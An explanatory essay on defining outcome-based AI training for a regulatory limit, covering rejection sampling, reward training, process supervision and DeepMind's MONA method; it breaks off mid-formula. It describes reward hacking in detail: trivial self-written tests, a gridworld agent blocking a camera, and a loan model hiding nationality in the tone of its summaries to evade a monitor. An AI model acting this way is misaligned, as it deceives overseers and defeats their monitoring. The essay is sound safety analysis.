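# Defining outcome-based training so that a limit also covers filtered data, deployment feedback, checkpoint selection and search

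## What outcome-based training is and why a rule might limit it

Outcome-based training shapes an AI model using measurements of what happened after a model acted. These measurements, called outcome signals, include whether a program passed its tests, how much money a trading agent made, and how many users came back the next month. The main alternative is process-based training, in which an overseer judges the steps a model takes or proposes without seeing how they turn out. Some safety proposals would limit developers' use of outcome signals, because a model that learns from results may learn ways of getting them that nobody wanted. Such a limit needs a definition that covers more than reinforcement learning, because results can shape a model in several other ways.

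### How developers train and test a language model

A developer first pretrains a language model on a very large body of text. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gives a high probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word). *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (Patel, 2025) gives the quantity to minimise as the sum of −log π(aₜ | sₜ) over every position t in the text, where aₜ is the token that actually comes next, sₜ is everything before it, and π is the probability that the model assigns. For example, training raises the probability of "jumps" after "The quick brown fox". The formula does not depend on whether the text is true or useful.

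A pretrained model continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Fine-tuning on examples corrects this. The developer collects questions with good answers and runs the same next-word training on this smaller, better dataset. Good answers are expensive to write, so developers often have the model produce them. They sample several responses to a prompt, rank them, discard all but the best and fine-tune on what remains. Patel describes this procedure, which is usually called rejection sampling. The weights still change only through next-word prediction, but the model now trains on responses that were selected by score.

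In reward training, the kind of reinforcement learning at issue here, the training algorithm uses the score directly to update the weights. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes an example. The model writes 16 answers to each question, and each answer i receives a reward rᵢ. The algorithm computes an advantage, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation, over the 16 rewards. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. A clipping term and a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model limit large changes. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The wrong answers therefore change the weights too, whereas rejection sampling discards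 them.

During training, the developer saves copies of the model, known as checkpoints, and tests them. A test is a held-out evaluation if the developer uses the results only to report how good the model is, and not to decide how to build it. If the results influence which checkpoint the developer keeps or what the model trains on next, the test is no longer held out, and whether it counts as training is one of the harder questions a definition must answer.

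### Scoring the answer or scoring the steps

In machine learning, training is "outcome-based" when the reward comes at the end of the attempt, and an exact-match check, a learned judge or a program may supply that reward (*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, 2025). Safety writers tend to mean consequences in the world. The two senses are nearly the same for a mathematics problem, where the result is the final answer, which is one reason the early experiments used mathematics.

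In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind ran what they believed was the first full comparison of process-based and outcome-based training on a natural-language task. Until then, the distinction had appeared mostly in blog posts. They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems with whole-number answers, and a base model with 70 billion parameters. The process-trained version learned to imitate step-by-step solutions written by people. The outcome-trained version had only five worked examples, in its prompt. It generated 96 attempts at each problem, and the researchers kept those that ended in the right number, fine-tuned the model on them, and repeated the cycle.

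They then measured how often the final answer was wrong and, among problems with a right answer, how often human annotators found at least one wrong step. The final answer was wrong 23.5% of the time for the outcome-trained model and 22.3% for the process-trained one. Among problems with a right answer, annotators found a wrong step in 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's solutions and 11.4% of the process-trained model's. The exact size of this second gap deserves little weight because annotators often disagreed. The outcome-trained model's figure is 7.9% if both annotators had to flag a mistake and 31.7% if one was enough. In one example of such an error, a man uses six face masks a day, and the question is how many he uses every two days. The model's solution stated that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two, and reached the correct answer of 12.

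The contrast is less clear when training uses a reward model, which is a separate model that predicts a score. Uesato and colleagues trained one only on whether final answers were right, yet its predictions agreed more often with human labels for individual steps (85%) than with the answer labels it had learned from (77%). Reinforcement learning against this reward model, instead of the bare answer check, cut reasoning errors from 12.4% to 5.5%. The researchers suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for the reward model than working out the answer, and they warn that this may hold only in mathematics, where bad steps seldom lead to good answers.

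In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI revisited the question with a stronger model, harder problems (the MATH collection) and far more human labour. They used the same model to write the solutions and varied only the reward model that ranked them. For the process version, people marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, producing 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. For the outcome version, a program checked final answers. They tested both with best-of-n, which means producing n outputs and keeping the one that scores highest. With 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, the process-trained reward model picked a correct solution 78.2% of the time, the outcome-trained one 72.4%, and a simple majority vote 69.6%.

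Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that the two training sets were not comparable, because the outcome set was about ten times larger and the process set was heavily biased towards convincing wrong solutions. They therefore repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on identical data, using the large process-trained model in place of human labellers, and process scoring again performed better at every data size. In *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), OpenAI called this a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better, but said it was unknown whether the result would hold beyond mathematics.

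This process-based project used outcome signals in two ways. The researchers fine-tuned the solution-writing model on attempts that had reached the right answer, to teach it the step-by-step format. They also used final answers to choose which solutions the labellers should see. Neither choice was meant to teach the model to get results, but the project, a showcase for process supervision, would still break a rule against outcome signals if the rule were read strictly enough.

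### Why anyone would want a limit

The worry is older than language models. OpenAI's December 2016 post *Faulty reward functions in the wild* used a game-playing agent to show how a badly specified reward can lead an agent to subvert its environment, collecting reward at the expense of every other measure of success. This behavior is usually called reward hacking, and it was harmless in the game.

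Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant whose training rewards total user satisfaction over many conversations. It can score well by nudging users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If an overseer instead scores each action by itself, the assistant may still change its users, but the change no longer raises the score for the action that caused it, so training does not favour it. The argument depends on the overseer not seeing the later results. Ought, a research organisation that built a process-based AI research assistant, raised a broader long-term concern in a 2022 essay. It argued that any practical measure captures whether things seem good and cannot fully separate that from whether they are good. If capable systems can raise the measure more easily by compromising sensors or corrupting institutions, Ought argued, they eventually will.

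The evidence for the two complaints differs. The first is that the model finds methods its overseers would reject. Developers now treat this as a routine hazard of reward training. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, guidelines OpenAI issued on 29 September 2026 advise developers not to reinforce reward hacks and to have graders penalise models that exploit their test environments. OpenAI's remedy is to improve the scoring and keep reward training.

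The second complaint is that overseers cannot follow what the model does. DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero purely by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers and proper formatting, and found that its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested a small open model on 40 tasks. They cut its written reasoning short at successive points to see whether the answer changed, and they checked whether a second model gave the same answer from the reasoning alone as it did when it could see the question. After outcome-based training, the answer depended less on the reasoning in 19 tasks, and the reasoning became less sufficient for the second model in 17. This seems to be partly because the small model could do many of these tasks without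 written reasoning. Both measures reliably improved where accuracy rose by more than 50 points.

These findings support a milder conclusion than the fear that prompted them. A model whose reasoning is unreadable may still be using an acceptable method, but an overseer who reads the reasoning cannot tell whether it is.

Scoring the steps does not remove the danger by itself either. DeepSeek tried step-level reward models early in the R1 project and abandoned them. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the company found it hard to define a step in general reasoning or judge whether an intermediate step is correct, and it concluded that the model would inevitably learn to game a learned judge. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes the same weakness in learned step-scorers and adds that when an agent clicks, searches or edits files, it is often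 unclear whether a single action was correct. Researchers have had to estimate this from the eventual outcome, so the resulting step scores are indirect outcome signals.

### What a limit would cost

The main drawback of a limit is lost capability. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned without human-written solutions. Its reward depended on whether the final answer matched the known one or the code passed a set of test cases, with a small component for formatting. Over 10,400 training steps, its average score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Outcome signals also require little human labour. A program can check millions of answers overnight. Uesato and colleagues counted between one and four tokens of human labelling per question for their outcome-trained model, compared with hundreds for their process-trained one.

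Judging steps also requires somebody who understands them. Uesato and colleagues give the example of chip design, where a developer can train a system on the power consumption and area of its layouts, but scoring its individual decisions would take detailed expertise in chip layout. Lightman and colleagues found an advantage for judging steps in a subject where competent people can say whether a line is right, and after those people had supplied 800,000 labels. A limit would therefore reduce performance most in fields where human judgement is weak. Ought, which favours process-based systems, concedes that training the whole system on results almost always does better on any single metric. It expected strong commercial pressure towards such training, and thought that future norms and laws might push the other way. Some tasks would lose little, such as thirty-year forecasting, because nobody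 can train on the outcomes of those forecasts today.

A sceptic of limits can also point to milder repairs. Yu and colleagues found that a little fine-tuning on good reasoning before reward training restored much of what had been lost. An extra reward for reasoning that the answer depends on and that a second model can check did the same, without reducing accuracy. DeepSeek-AI added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance. Such repairs make reasoning easier to read, but they do much less about a readable plan that a sensible overseer would have rejected.

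### A coding assistant and a pledge

Suppose a company that sells a coding assistant pledges not to reward the model based on whether its code works. Instead, reviewers will score each proposed change before anyone runs it, based on how sensible it looks. The company keeps its pledge about rewards but then does four other things.

- (a) It runs the tests on transcripts of the assistant's past work and fine-tunes only on the transcripts whose tests passed.
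- (b) It retrains the model on which suggestions users accept.
- (c) It saves 20 checkpoints, runs a test suite on each, and keeps the one with the highest pass rate.
- (d) It has the model write 16 programs for every customer request, runs them all, and serves one that passes.

Which of the four breaks the pledge?

Practice (a) uses filtered data, training examples that the developer keeps or drops according to a score. No reward enters the weight updates. Uesato and colleagues produced their outcome-trained model in almost exactly this way, and they described the procedure as reinforcement learning. Practice (b) uses deployment feedback, signals from real use. A user's acceptance of a suggestion may reflect how it looked at a glance, much like the opinions of the company's own reviewers, or what happened when the user ran it, and the company's logs may not distinguish the two.

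Practice (c) changes no weights, but the test results determine which model customers get. Researchers often do this. Uesato and colleagues, for example, trained for five rounds and kept the model with the lowest error on final answers. Practice (d) is inference-time search, in which the company generates and scores many outputs while the model is in use, without changing the model. If the company later fine-tunes the model on the winning programs, (d) becomes (a).

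The company also needs to run tests to find out whether its product works well. A definition that forbade it to look at the results would do more harm than good, and nobody proposes one. The difficulty is specifying what the company may do after seeing the results.

One answer is a narrow definition that counts only rewards used to update the model. Under it, the company has kept its pledge in (a), (c) and (d), and (b) depends on whether the acceptances enter training as a numerical reward. A second answer is a broad definition that covers any use of observed results to shape the model. Practices (a), (b) and (c) then break the pledge, and so does (d) if "the model" includes the whole system that customers use. A third answer is to regulate something other than the training method, such as what the finished assistant can do or how it behaves in tests. An inspector would then examine the assistant,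 and the company could train it however it liked.

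## A narrow definition based on rewards that update the model

Under the narrow definition, a practice is outcome-based training only if the developer computes a score after the model's actions have had their effects and uses that score to update the model's weights. For example, a company that updates a trading agent's weights to reward last month's profit is doing outcome-based training, but a company that only reports the profit is not.

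### The case for keeping it narrow

An inspector can check a rule like this because reward training needs a function that returns a number for each attempt, and the inspector can read that function. An inspector would easily have seen that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's function depended on results. Logs show when the system computed each score and which update used it. Other uses of results are harder to trace. If a researcher sees a test score and decides to collect more data of a certain kind, there may be no record of why except her memory.

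Developers also know when they are training a model on rewards, because it takes dedicated software and a good deal of computing time. Ought remarked in 2022 that DeepMind and OpenAI had better infrastructure for training on outcomes than for collecting human judgements of steps. A limit based on this definition doesn't cover ordinary testing, so a developer can run a test suite every night and publish the scores.

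The narrow definition can also be defended on principle. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) describes the danger as gradual. A model does something mildly bad while pursuing a task, such as misleading someone. Nobody notices, the model does better at the task, and training strengthens the habit. Over many updates the behaviour grows bolder and better hidden, until the model can escape control. Each round of this cycle depends on a weight update driven by results, so a rule about such updates addresses the cause. It does not address a model that behaves perfectly throughout training and then turns on its developers, which Byrnes treats as a separate and much harder problem.

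### Where the training signal has to stop

The most careful form of the narrow view comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who credits the idea mainly to the researcher Paul Christiano. In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022), he proposed giving a model tasks of the form "produce a plan to accomplish X that looks good to humans" and rewarding it for the plan, whatever happened afterwards. The model could then raise its reward only by influencing the one person reading the plan, not by interfering with events in the world.

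In Byrnes's reconstruction, the principle behind this is that the developer never passes a training signal back through a sequence that includes the model's real-world actions and their consequences. His version of the procedure is as follows.

1. The model thinks for a while, cut off from people and from the live internet.
2. It proposes a step that it cannot carry out from inside, such as sending an email or typing a command on a server.
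3. Usually a simple script carries out the proposal, and no training takes place.
4. Occasionally the developer freezes the run, judges how sensible the proposal looks without executing it, and updates the model on that judgement.
5. The update reaches back only as far as the end of the previous step. It treats everything earlier as fixed.

Item 5 is the cut, which stops later rewards from counting towards earlier steps. Ordinary reward training favours the action at step i that leads to the largest value of rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Suppose a model looking for a cheaper lidar unit (a laser sensor for cars) lists the available designs, emails a supplier and writes a recommendation. The recommendation earns 1 and the earlier steps earn 0. With γ set to 1, the email receives a credit of 1. If a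 lie in the email produced better price data, training reinforces the lie. With the cut, the email receives only the score that an auditor gave it before it was sent.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) turned the idea into an algorithm called MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). Training favours the action that maximises the sum of rᵢ and an approval reward, which an overseer gives according to how useful the action looks in advance. The overseer supplies all the foresight, so the model learns long-range plans only where the overseer can see why they are useful.

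They tested it on a two-step coding task. A language model first wrote test cases for a problem, earning a reward if the tests were valid and correct, whether or not they covered the problem well. It then earned a reward for writing code that passed its own tests. Ordinary reward training taught the model to write tests that all had the same correct output, which made the second step trivial. It earned a high measured reward but scored low on good held-out tests. The version with the cut earned less measured reward and wrote better programs. In the main experiments both versions received identical rewards, as one of the researchers explained in the comments on a post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, so the difference came entirely from how far back rewards were credited to earlier steps. The researchers built these tasks to make the failure easy to see, and the language-model tasks had only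 two steps, so the results show that the cut can work but give little evidence of how often it would matter in commercial training.

### Five hours out of sight

Suppose the model thinks for five hours, in a form no human can follow, and then proposes an email. Byrnes concluded that this still counts as process-based in Karnofsky's sense, provided the model had no internet access or contact with people in the meantime. The principle restricts only what a training signal may pass through, so it allows any amount of unobserved thinking. The isolated model cannot affect the world, so the update cannot strengthen a habit of harming it. The update can still strengthen habits of thought, including skill at guessing what the auditor likes. Byrnes accepts that such training teaches a model to make its proposals look better than they are, and perhaps to mislead auditors on points they cannot check.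 He finds this much less alarming than a model that manipulates people into helping it escape.

The two men disagreed about whether the isolation was essential. In *All of HoldenKarnofsky's Comments + Replies*, a forum page that preserves parts of their exchange, Karnofsky said the idea was "not at all about boxing". Byrnes answered with an example in which a model with free internet access breaks into a website, reads a paywalled textbook on cutting manufacturing costs, and proposes an excellent first step. The auditor, who sees only the proposal, rewards it, and the reward reinforces breaking in. Karnofsky replied that the developer could otherwise let the model act freely but forbid it to use browsers and other tools while it generates the alternatives that the auditor compares.

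A definition could also settle this by specifying where a step ends. For Farquhar and colleagues, a step ends when the model receives a reward or any response from its environment that it could act on. The break-in would then be a separate step, and the reward for the later proposal would not apply to it. Without such a rule, a company could call a month of autonomous work a single step. Even the method's inventors allow some flexibility. In the comments on their post, one of them suggested letting a computer-using agent take perhaps a hundred clicks per step and letting the overseer see the immediate result of an action. The paper's definition would count those clicks as many steps unless the agent saw no results between them. An overseer who sees which page loaded is also using a small outcome signal.

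Removing outcome-based rewards is likely to reduce performance. Byrnes imagines a model that is designing an aeroplane and proposes to ask a bolt supplier what temperature it used to temper its steel. That may be the right question, but an auditor would need to know a great deal about the project to distinguish it from the many similar-sounding questions that lead nowhere. Byrnes suspects that a highly capable system trained this way could do nothing of significance, though his view depends on his expectations about how such systems will work. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend their method for the systems of early 2025, because they judged the risks from those systems too small to justify the likely loss of performance. A company under a rule like this would therefore have a strong incentive to adopt the loosest available reading of "process-based".

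### Disagreement over the word "process"

The term can be read loosely because the people who use it mean different things by it. Byrnes needed many hours and a 7,000-word comment thread to work out what Karnofsky meant. He had assumed that the method relied on an unstated limit on how much hidden processing the model does between its visible outputs. Karnofsky did not mean that, but it is close to what Ought meant. Ought wanted systems built from tasks that people can understand, with direct supervision of the reasoning and as little opaque computation as possible. Five hours of unreadable thought would be acceptable under Karnofsky's definition but not under Ought's.

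Byrnes thought the label was "almost a shell game" before he understood the approach, since each printed proposal is the outcome of a hidden process. When Karnofsky described a model that spends ten years producing a plan, Byrnes wanted to call the ten years the process and the plan the outcome. Karnofsky conceded that the distinction is not a clean binary. He thinks it depends mainly on whether the updates reward achieving X or reward Y for seeming a well-reasoned step towards X.

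The mathematics experiments use "process-based" in another sense, for supervision that covers the individual steps of a solution. Such supervision does not imply a cut in the training signal. If ordinary reward training adds up the step scores, a good score at step five still rewards whatever happened at step two. Farquhar and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning with step-level rewards produced the same failures that their method prevented. A law that told developers to "use process-based training" would thus let them choose between cutting the training signal, limiting hidden computation and marking each line of working. A narrow definition is safer if it leaves out "process-based" and describes the update itself.

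### Preference ratings, reward models and sandboxed tests

Many practices are easy to classify under the narrow definition. It covers rewarding an agent for money earned or users retained. It excludes pretraining, fine-tuning on solutions that people wrote, and rewarding a plan that an engineer rated before anyone carried it out.

Human preference ratings are harder to classify. Usually a rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, and the developer trains the model towards the kind of answer raters pick. The rating comes after the model has answered but before anyone has acted on the answer, for example by following its medical advice or investing money. On Karnofsky's principle this is approval of a proposal, and Farquhar and colleagues list human preferences among the legitimate sources of approval reward. They add that their method cannot fix the best-known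 fault of such ratings, sycophancy, in which a model learns to say what raters already believe. Flattery takes a single step, so a cut between steps does not prevent it. A preference rating of one answer is therefore outside the narrow definition, but training on it can still teach a model to please people at the expense of the truth.

The same thumbs-up can fall inside the definition if the rater gives it later. In *Success without dignity*, Karnofsky (2023) uses "outcome-based" for a long episode of unsupervised steps that ends with humans approving or disapproving of the outcome. A rating at the end of a twenty-turn conversation is similar, because the model's early messages have already changed the person whose later reactions the rater judges. Ought went further and classed a search engine tuned for high user ratings as outcome-based, while treating human feedback on small sub-tasks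 as process-based. Who gave the rating doesn't determine whether it is outcome-based, so the definition has to specify what the rater had seen. A log that records only a thumbs-up lacks that information.

A learned reward model scores an answer before anyone acts on it, so by timing alone the score is not an outcome signal. But its developer may have trained it on outcomes, as Uesato and colleagues did with final answers. A company could train a reward model on which of its assistant's past programs worked, use the predictions as rewards, and truthfully say that it gave every reward before anyone used the answer. Farquhar and colleagues exclude such scores by ruling out approval that includes step rewards reverse-engineered from outcomes. They also report that multi-step reward hacking can return when approval depends on outcomes, even with the cut in place. An inspector applying their exclusion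 must trace the reward model's training data as well as read the reward function, which makes the narrow definition less simple. The exclusion also needs a boundary, because a human engineer's judgement comes from years of seeing what worked. A workable boundary would exclude only scores learned from the results of the developer's own models.

The most important uncertainty is whether the narrow definition covers automated tests in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment where the model's code can run without affecting anything outside. The model writes a program, the sandbox runs it, and the model earns a reward if the program passes. The definition's literal wording covers this, since the program has run and the score records what happened, but its purpose may not, because no real-world action took place. Byrnes's account supports both readings. His general principle concerns consequences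 in the real world, but his procedure allows training signals only from a judgement made before anybody executes the proposal. Farquhar and colleagues take the permissive side in practice, since their method rewards the code-writing step for passing tests. This led to a minor hack in some runs, where the model wrote a function with a separate branch for each test case, and the researchers discouraged it by penalising long functions. Karnofsky describes a worse possibility, in which the code corrupts its development environment so that it appears to work better than it does.

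If sandboxed tests count, the definition covers DeepSeek-R1-Zero's entire training run. Otherwise, a developer may continue reward training in mathematics and programming, and the limit applies mainly to agents that learn from real customers, markets and correspondents. A drafter has to state whether sandboxed tests count, because the phrase "played out" could be read either way.

### Four routes that remain open

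One objection to even a perfectly drafted narrow definition is that the coding assistant's company could use all four of its routes at once and pass an honest inspection, as long as it treated accepted suggestions as examples to imitate and did not convert them into rewards.

Defenders of the narrow view can answer that these routes are weaker. Filtering only removes failures, whereas reward training also pushes the model away from them. Picking one checkpoint out of 20 is a single choice, while a reward training run makes thousands of updates, each building on the last. Search at run time doesn't change the model, so a bad habit that search selects once is no more likely to appear the next day. Some would add that choosing between finished models is validation rather than training. The danger in Byrnes's account comes from accumulation, and on this view only reward updates accumulate fast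 enough to matter.

This reply depends on how much each route can change a model's behaviour compared with rewards, which experiments can test. If filtering or search can change it about as much, a limit based on the narrow definition prohibits rewards but permits other methods with a similar effect.

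## A broad definition based on any use of observed results

Under the broad definition, a developer does outcome-based training whenever it measures what happened after a model acted and lets that measurement influence the model in any way.

The argument for a broad definition is that a model may learn ways of getting results that its overseers would have rejected, and several training methods carry this risk. Suppose a trading agent discovers that spreading a false rumour raises its profit. Its developer could reward profitable trades directly, fine-tune the agent on the month's most profitable transcripts, or train a second model to predict profit and use the predictions as rewards. Any of these methods would make the agent more inclined to spread rumours, because each uses profit to determine what the agent learns.

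### Ought's spectrum and why a law cannot copy it

The broadest version of this view comes from a 2022 essay in which Ought placed machine-learning systems on a spectrum from process-based to outcome-based. A system is at the outcome end if its developer optimises it according to "how well it's doing empirically". Reinforcement learning, architecture search and gradient descent all meet this criterion. Architecture search automatically tries many network designs and keeps those with the lowest validation loss, which is the error on data held back from training. Gradient descent adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error. Neural networks are therefore always outcome-based to some extent, since every layer ends up with whatever weights make the whole network work.

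At the process end, people trust a system because they understand why it should work. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to deploy correctly because they understood its plan and modules, not because they had watched many similar telescopes unfold. Ought expected most practical systems to fall somewhere in between. A business adviser might imitate decisions that a human approved in advance, but use predicted long-term metrics to choose among options that look equally good. Ought accepted such mixtures and thought we would be "likely in good shape" if most systems are largely process-based, with small amounts of outcome optimisation, when AI becomes transformative.

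Ought's criterion places systems on a spectrum, which suits a research organisation deciding what to build, but a prohibition needs a yes-or-no test. Every neural network is partly outcome-based on this criterion. Even pretraining would count, because gradient descent reduces a measured error. A statute that adopted the criterion literally would therefore ban machine learning. Banning only heavy reliance on outcomes would require a measure of reliance, which the essay does not supply.

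The obvious fix is to narrow the word "result" so that an outcome signal has to measure what happened after the model acted. This excludes pretraining, in which the model predicts existing text and takes no action. It also excludes architecture search on prediction error, but it still covers an architecture search that keeps whichever network earns the most money as a trading agent.

This repair still allows training on some information about results. Published code is more likely to be code that worked, so a model trained on it learns something about what works. Those are the results of other people's actions, and a broad definition has to exclude them or it will cover all training again. The case is harder when earlier versions of the same model wrote the text and people kept it online because it proved useful.

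### What MONA allows to reach the model

MONA, the Google DeepMind method from the previous section, is the most detailed attempt to specify which information about results may reach a model. It favours the action that maximises rᴵ + rᴬ, where rᴵ is the environment's reward for this step alone and rᴬ is the overseer's approval reward. The restriction on where rᴬ comes from matters most for the broad definition.

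Farquhar and colleagues allow many sources for the approval function rᴬ. A developer can write it by hand, model it on human ratings, have an AI system look for signs of good reasoning, or even commission a research project to judge one step. But the developer cannot base it on direct observations of what the action led to. This rules out the popular shortcut of scoring a step by restarting the task from it many times and counting how often the task ends well.

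Their Theorem 3.1 states what the method achieves. It uses a causal influence diagram, a drawing in which arrows show which quantities affect which others. By an earlier result of Tom Everitt and colleagues, an agent has an incentive to control a quantity X exactly when a path of arrows runs from its decision, through X, to something that counts as reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning there is a path

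aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → sⱼ → rⱼ

for every later step j, where a is an action, s a state and r a reward. The agent therefore has an incentive to control every later state and reward. Under MONA, the only paths run from aᵢ through sᵢ to rᴵ and rᴬ for the current step. Later rewards aren't part of the objective, so no path leads to them. The agent has no incentive to set up a trick now that pays off in three steps' time.

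The theorem does not rule out every danger. The agent still has an incentive to manipulate whoever supplies the approval, for example by making a rater believe that an action will turn out well. It may also find a multi-step trick by chance if the first step happens to score well by itself. The researchers consider such accidents much less dangerous than training that searches for these tricks.

The proof also assumes a diagram in which approval depends only on the current step. If the overseer instead bases approval on later events, the diagram gains arrows from those events into rᴬ, which restore the paths that the theorem excluded.

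### Three test environments

Farquhar and colleagues used three environments. The first was the coding task described earlier, in which a model writes tests and then a program to pass them. In the transcripts, both versions of the model were improving after 300 to 400 training steps. By about step 500, the version with ordinary training had begun to repeat one trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which was already in order, and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA version called Python's sorting function. A penalty on long programs probably encouraged the failure, since returning the input takes fewer characters than sorting it. The researchers had also told the model to behave like a bad programmer, so that training would have something to improve, and they believe this affected learning in subtle ways.

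Camera Dropbox is a small grid world with no language model. The agent should push one box into a hole. It earns 1 point for each box, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The agent can earn more by pushing one box in front of the camera and then putting both boxes in the hole. The agent learned to block the camera when training looked several steps ahead, but not when it looked only one step ahead. MONA training also removed the behavior from an agent that always cheated at the start, so the method does more than steer exploration away from cheating.

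In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) reports that the neural-network version of this agent cheated in 91.5% of episodes after ordinary training and behaved as intended in 7.7%. After MONA training, it cheated in 0% and behaved as intended in 99.9%. These figures come from result files that the DeepMind team released, so they confirm the published comparison but do not independently replicate it.

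The loan task concerns hidden reasoning. A language model reads a loan application and writes a summary for a later decision-maker. The same model then accepts or rejects the applicant, seeing only that summary. A monitoring model penalises any mention of nationality in the summary. The decision scores +1 if it matches the correct label and −1 if it doesn't.

The researchers generated the applications so that a model would get more reward by cheating. They first marked an applicant as acceptable if income exceeded expenses, then flipped 30% of the labels at random, and then made every accepted applicant Welsh and every rejected one English. A model that uses only the finances can be right 70% of the time, for an average reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while one that uses nationality can be right every time.

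The ordinary model scored above 0.4 while almost never triggering the monitor, and the MONA model scored about 0.4. To check the cause, the researchers changed only the applicants' stated nationality. The ordinary model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's did not change.

The ordinary model had hidden nationality in the tone of its summaries. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, the applicant earned $61,468 and spent $61,113. The summary said she had a very low debt-to-income ratio when she was Welsh, but warned that she had very little disposable income when she was English. The monitor apparently did not cause this. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information in its tone. They suspect the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before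 this training.

### Approval from a frozen model

The researchers then changed the source of the approval reward in the loan task but kept the one-step training. This experiment is the best evidence for the broad definition.

In the original MONA version, a language model read each summary and rated it for mentions of nationality. In the new version, a model with fixed weights read the summary and made the loan decision, and the score for that decision became the approval reward for the summary. Training still credited the summary-writing step only with its own reward, not with any reward from the agent's own later decision.

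In this arrangement, the agent gains nothing by agreeing on a code with its future self, because its future self's reward does not count. But it can still gain by influencing the frozen model. It learned to signal the applicant's nationality through the tone of the summary. The frozen model received gloomier summaries for English applicants and rejected more of them. Reward hacking had returned, and when the researchers changed the stated nationality, the decisions changed.

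A separate check suggests why the agent found this so easily. During ordinary training, the researchers tested how much reward an untrained model earned when it made decisions from the agent's summaries. Early on, it earned nearly as much as the agent did, so the agent's first trick needed no private code, since a gloomy summary sways almost any reader. The agent learned only later to decode its own summaries better than an outsider could. One-step training with the frozen model exposed the agent to the first trick, which needs no cooperation.

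A narrow definition based only on how far back rewards travel would treat both versions of the experiment alike. The broad definition separates them, because only the second version used an observed decision to score the summary. This is only one experiment, and the researchers had arranged its data to reward cheating.

### Six ways of building approval

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways an overseer can produce approval, ordered roughly from most to least safe. The list can serve as a scale of how much approval depends on outcomes.

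1. The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves, and approves a step if it would help them do so. This is among the safest options and the most restrictive, because the overseer must be able to complete the whole plan.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the step will be if the agent carries on, without watching it carry on. The main experiments used approval of this kind, and the researchers expect it to be the right choice in many cases.
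3. The overseer delegates the prediction to something more powerful, such as a research team or a prediction market.
4. The overseer finishes the task themselves, in a simulator or in reality, and bases approval on the result.
5. The overseer has the agent finish the task in a simulator and bases approval on the consequences.
6. The overseer has the agent finish the task in the real environment and calculates approval from the final reward exactly as ordinary reinforcement learning would.

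With the last method, MONA is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning. When the overseer finishes the task, the agent may steer them into unknowingly completing a trick. The same failure occurred in the frozen-model experiment, where the frozen model took the overseer's place.

A legal line fits naturally between delegated prediction and finishing the task, because that is where somebody first lets the action play out and observes the result. This line would be easy to state, but it does not match the danger exactly. In a prediction market on whether each loan summary will lead to a high score, traders may spot the hint about nationality, predict a high score and push up the price. The overseer then approves the summary based on the price, so training reinforces the trick even though nobody has observed that summary's result. The market also pays traders according to actual outcomes,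 so over time its prices come to reflect past results.

Training on outcomes in a simulator is sometimes less harmful than it looks, because an agent that finishes its task there cannot learn to exploit features of the real world that the simulator lacks. The MONA researchers think training this way gives up most of MONA's benefits but is better than nothing. A broad definition that treated the simulator and the real environment alike would give developers no reason to prefer the simulator.

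Nobody has yet mapped the scale in a realistic setting. Heath took a first step in Camera Dropbox by replacing the ideal approval function with learned ones. Two classifiers trained on sampled runs estimated how likely an action was to be part of intended behaviour and how likely it was to be part of cheating, and the difference between the estimates was the reward. The best run showed no cheating, but it produced the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for ideal approval.

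This result is little evidence of where the scale becomes dangerous. Heath trained the agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and attributes the poor performance to too little training. One of the classifiers had also learned to recognise cheating, which an overseer facing an unknown trick could not do.

### When step scores carry outcome information

A developer might try to comply with a limit on outcome-based training by dropping the final reward and scoring only the steps. Recent theory shows that step scores can contain all the information in the final reward.

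In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) study the case where a developer has records of many attempts but knows only the total reward R for each. Using half of the data, the developer searches a set of candidate step-scoring functions for the one whose scores, added up over each attempt, come closest to R. The developer then uses that function to assign a reward to every step in the other half. Any algorithm that needs step rewards can use the resulting dataset.

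Their first theorem bounds the error. For any way of behaving π, the expected total under the learned step scores differs from the true expected total by at most a constant times

H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|ℛ|/δ) / n),

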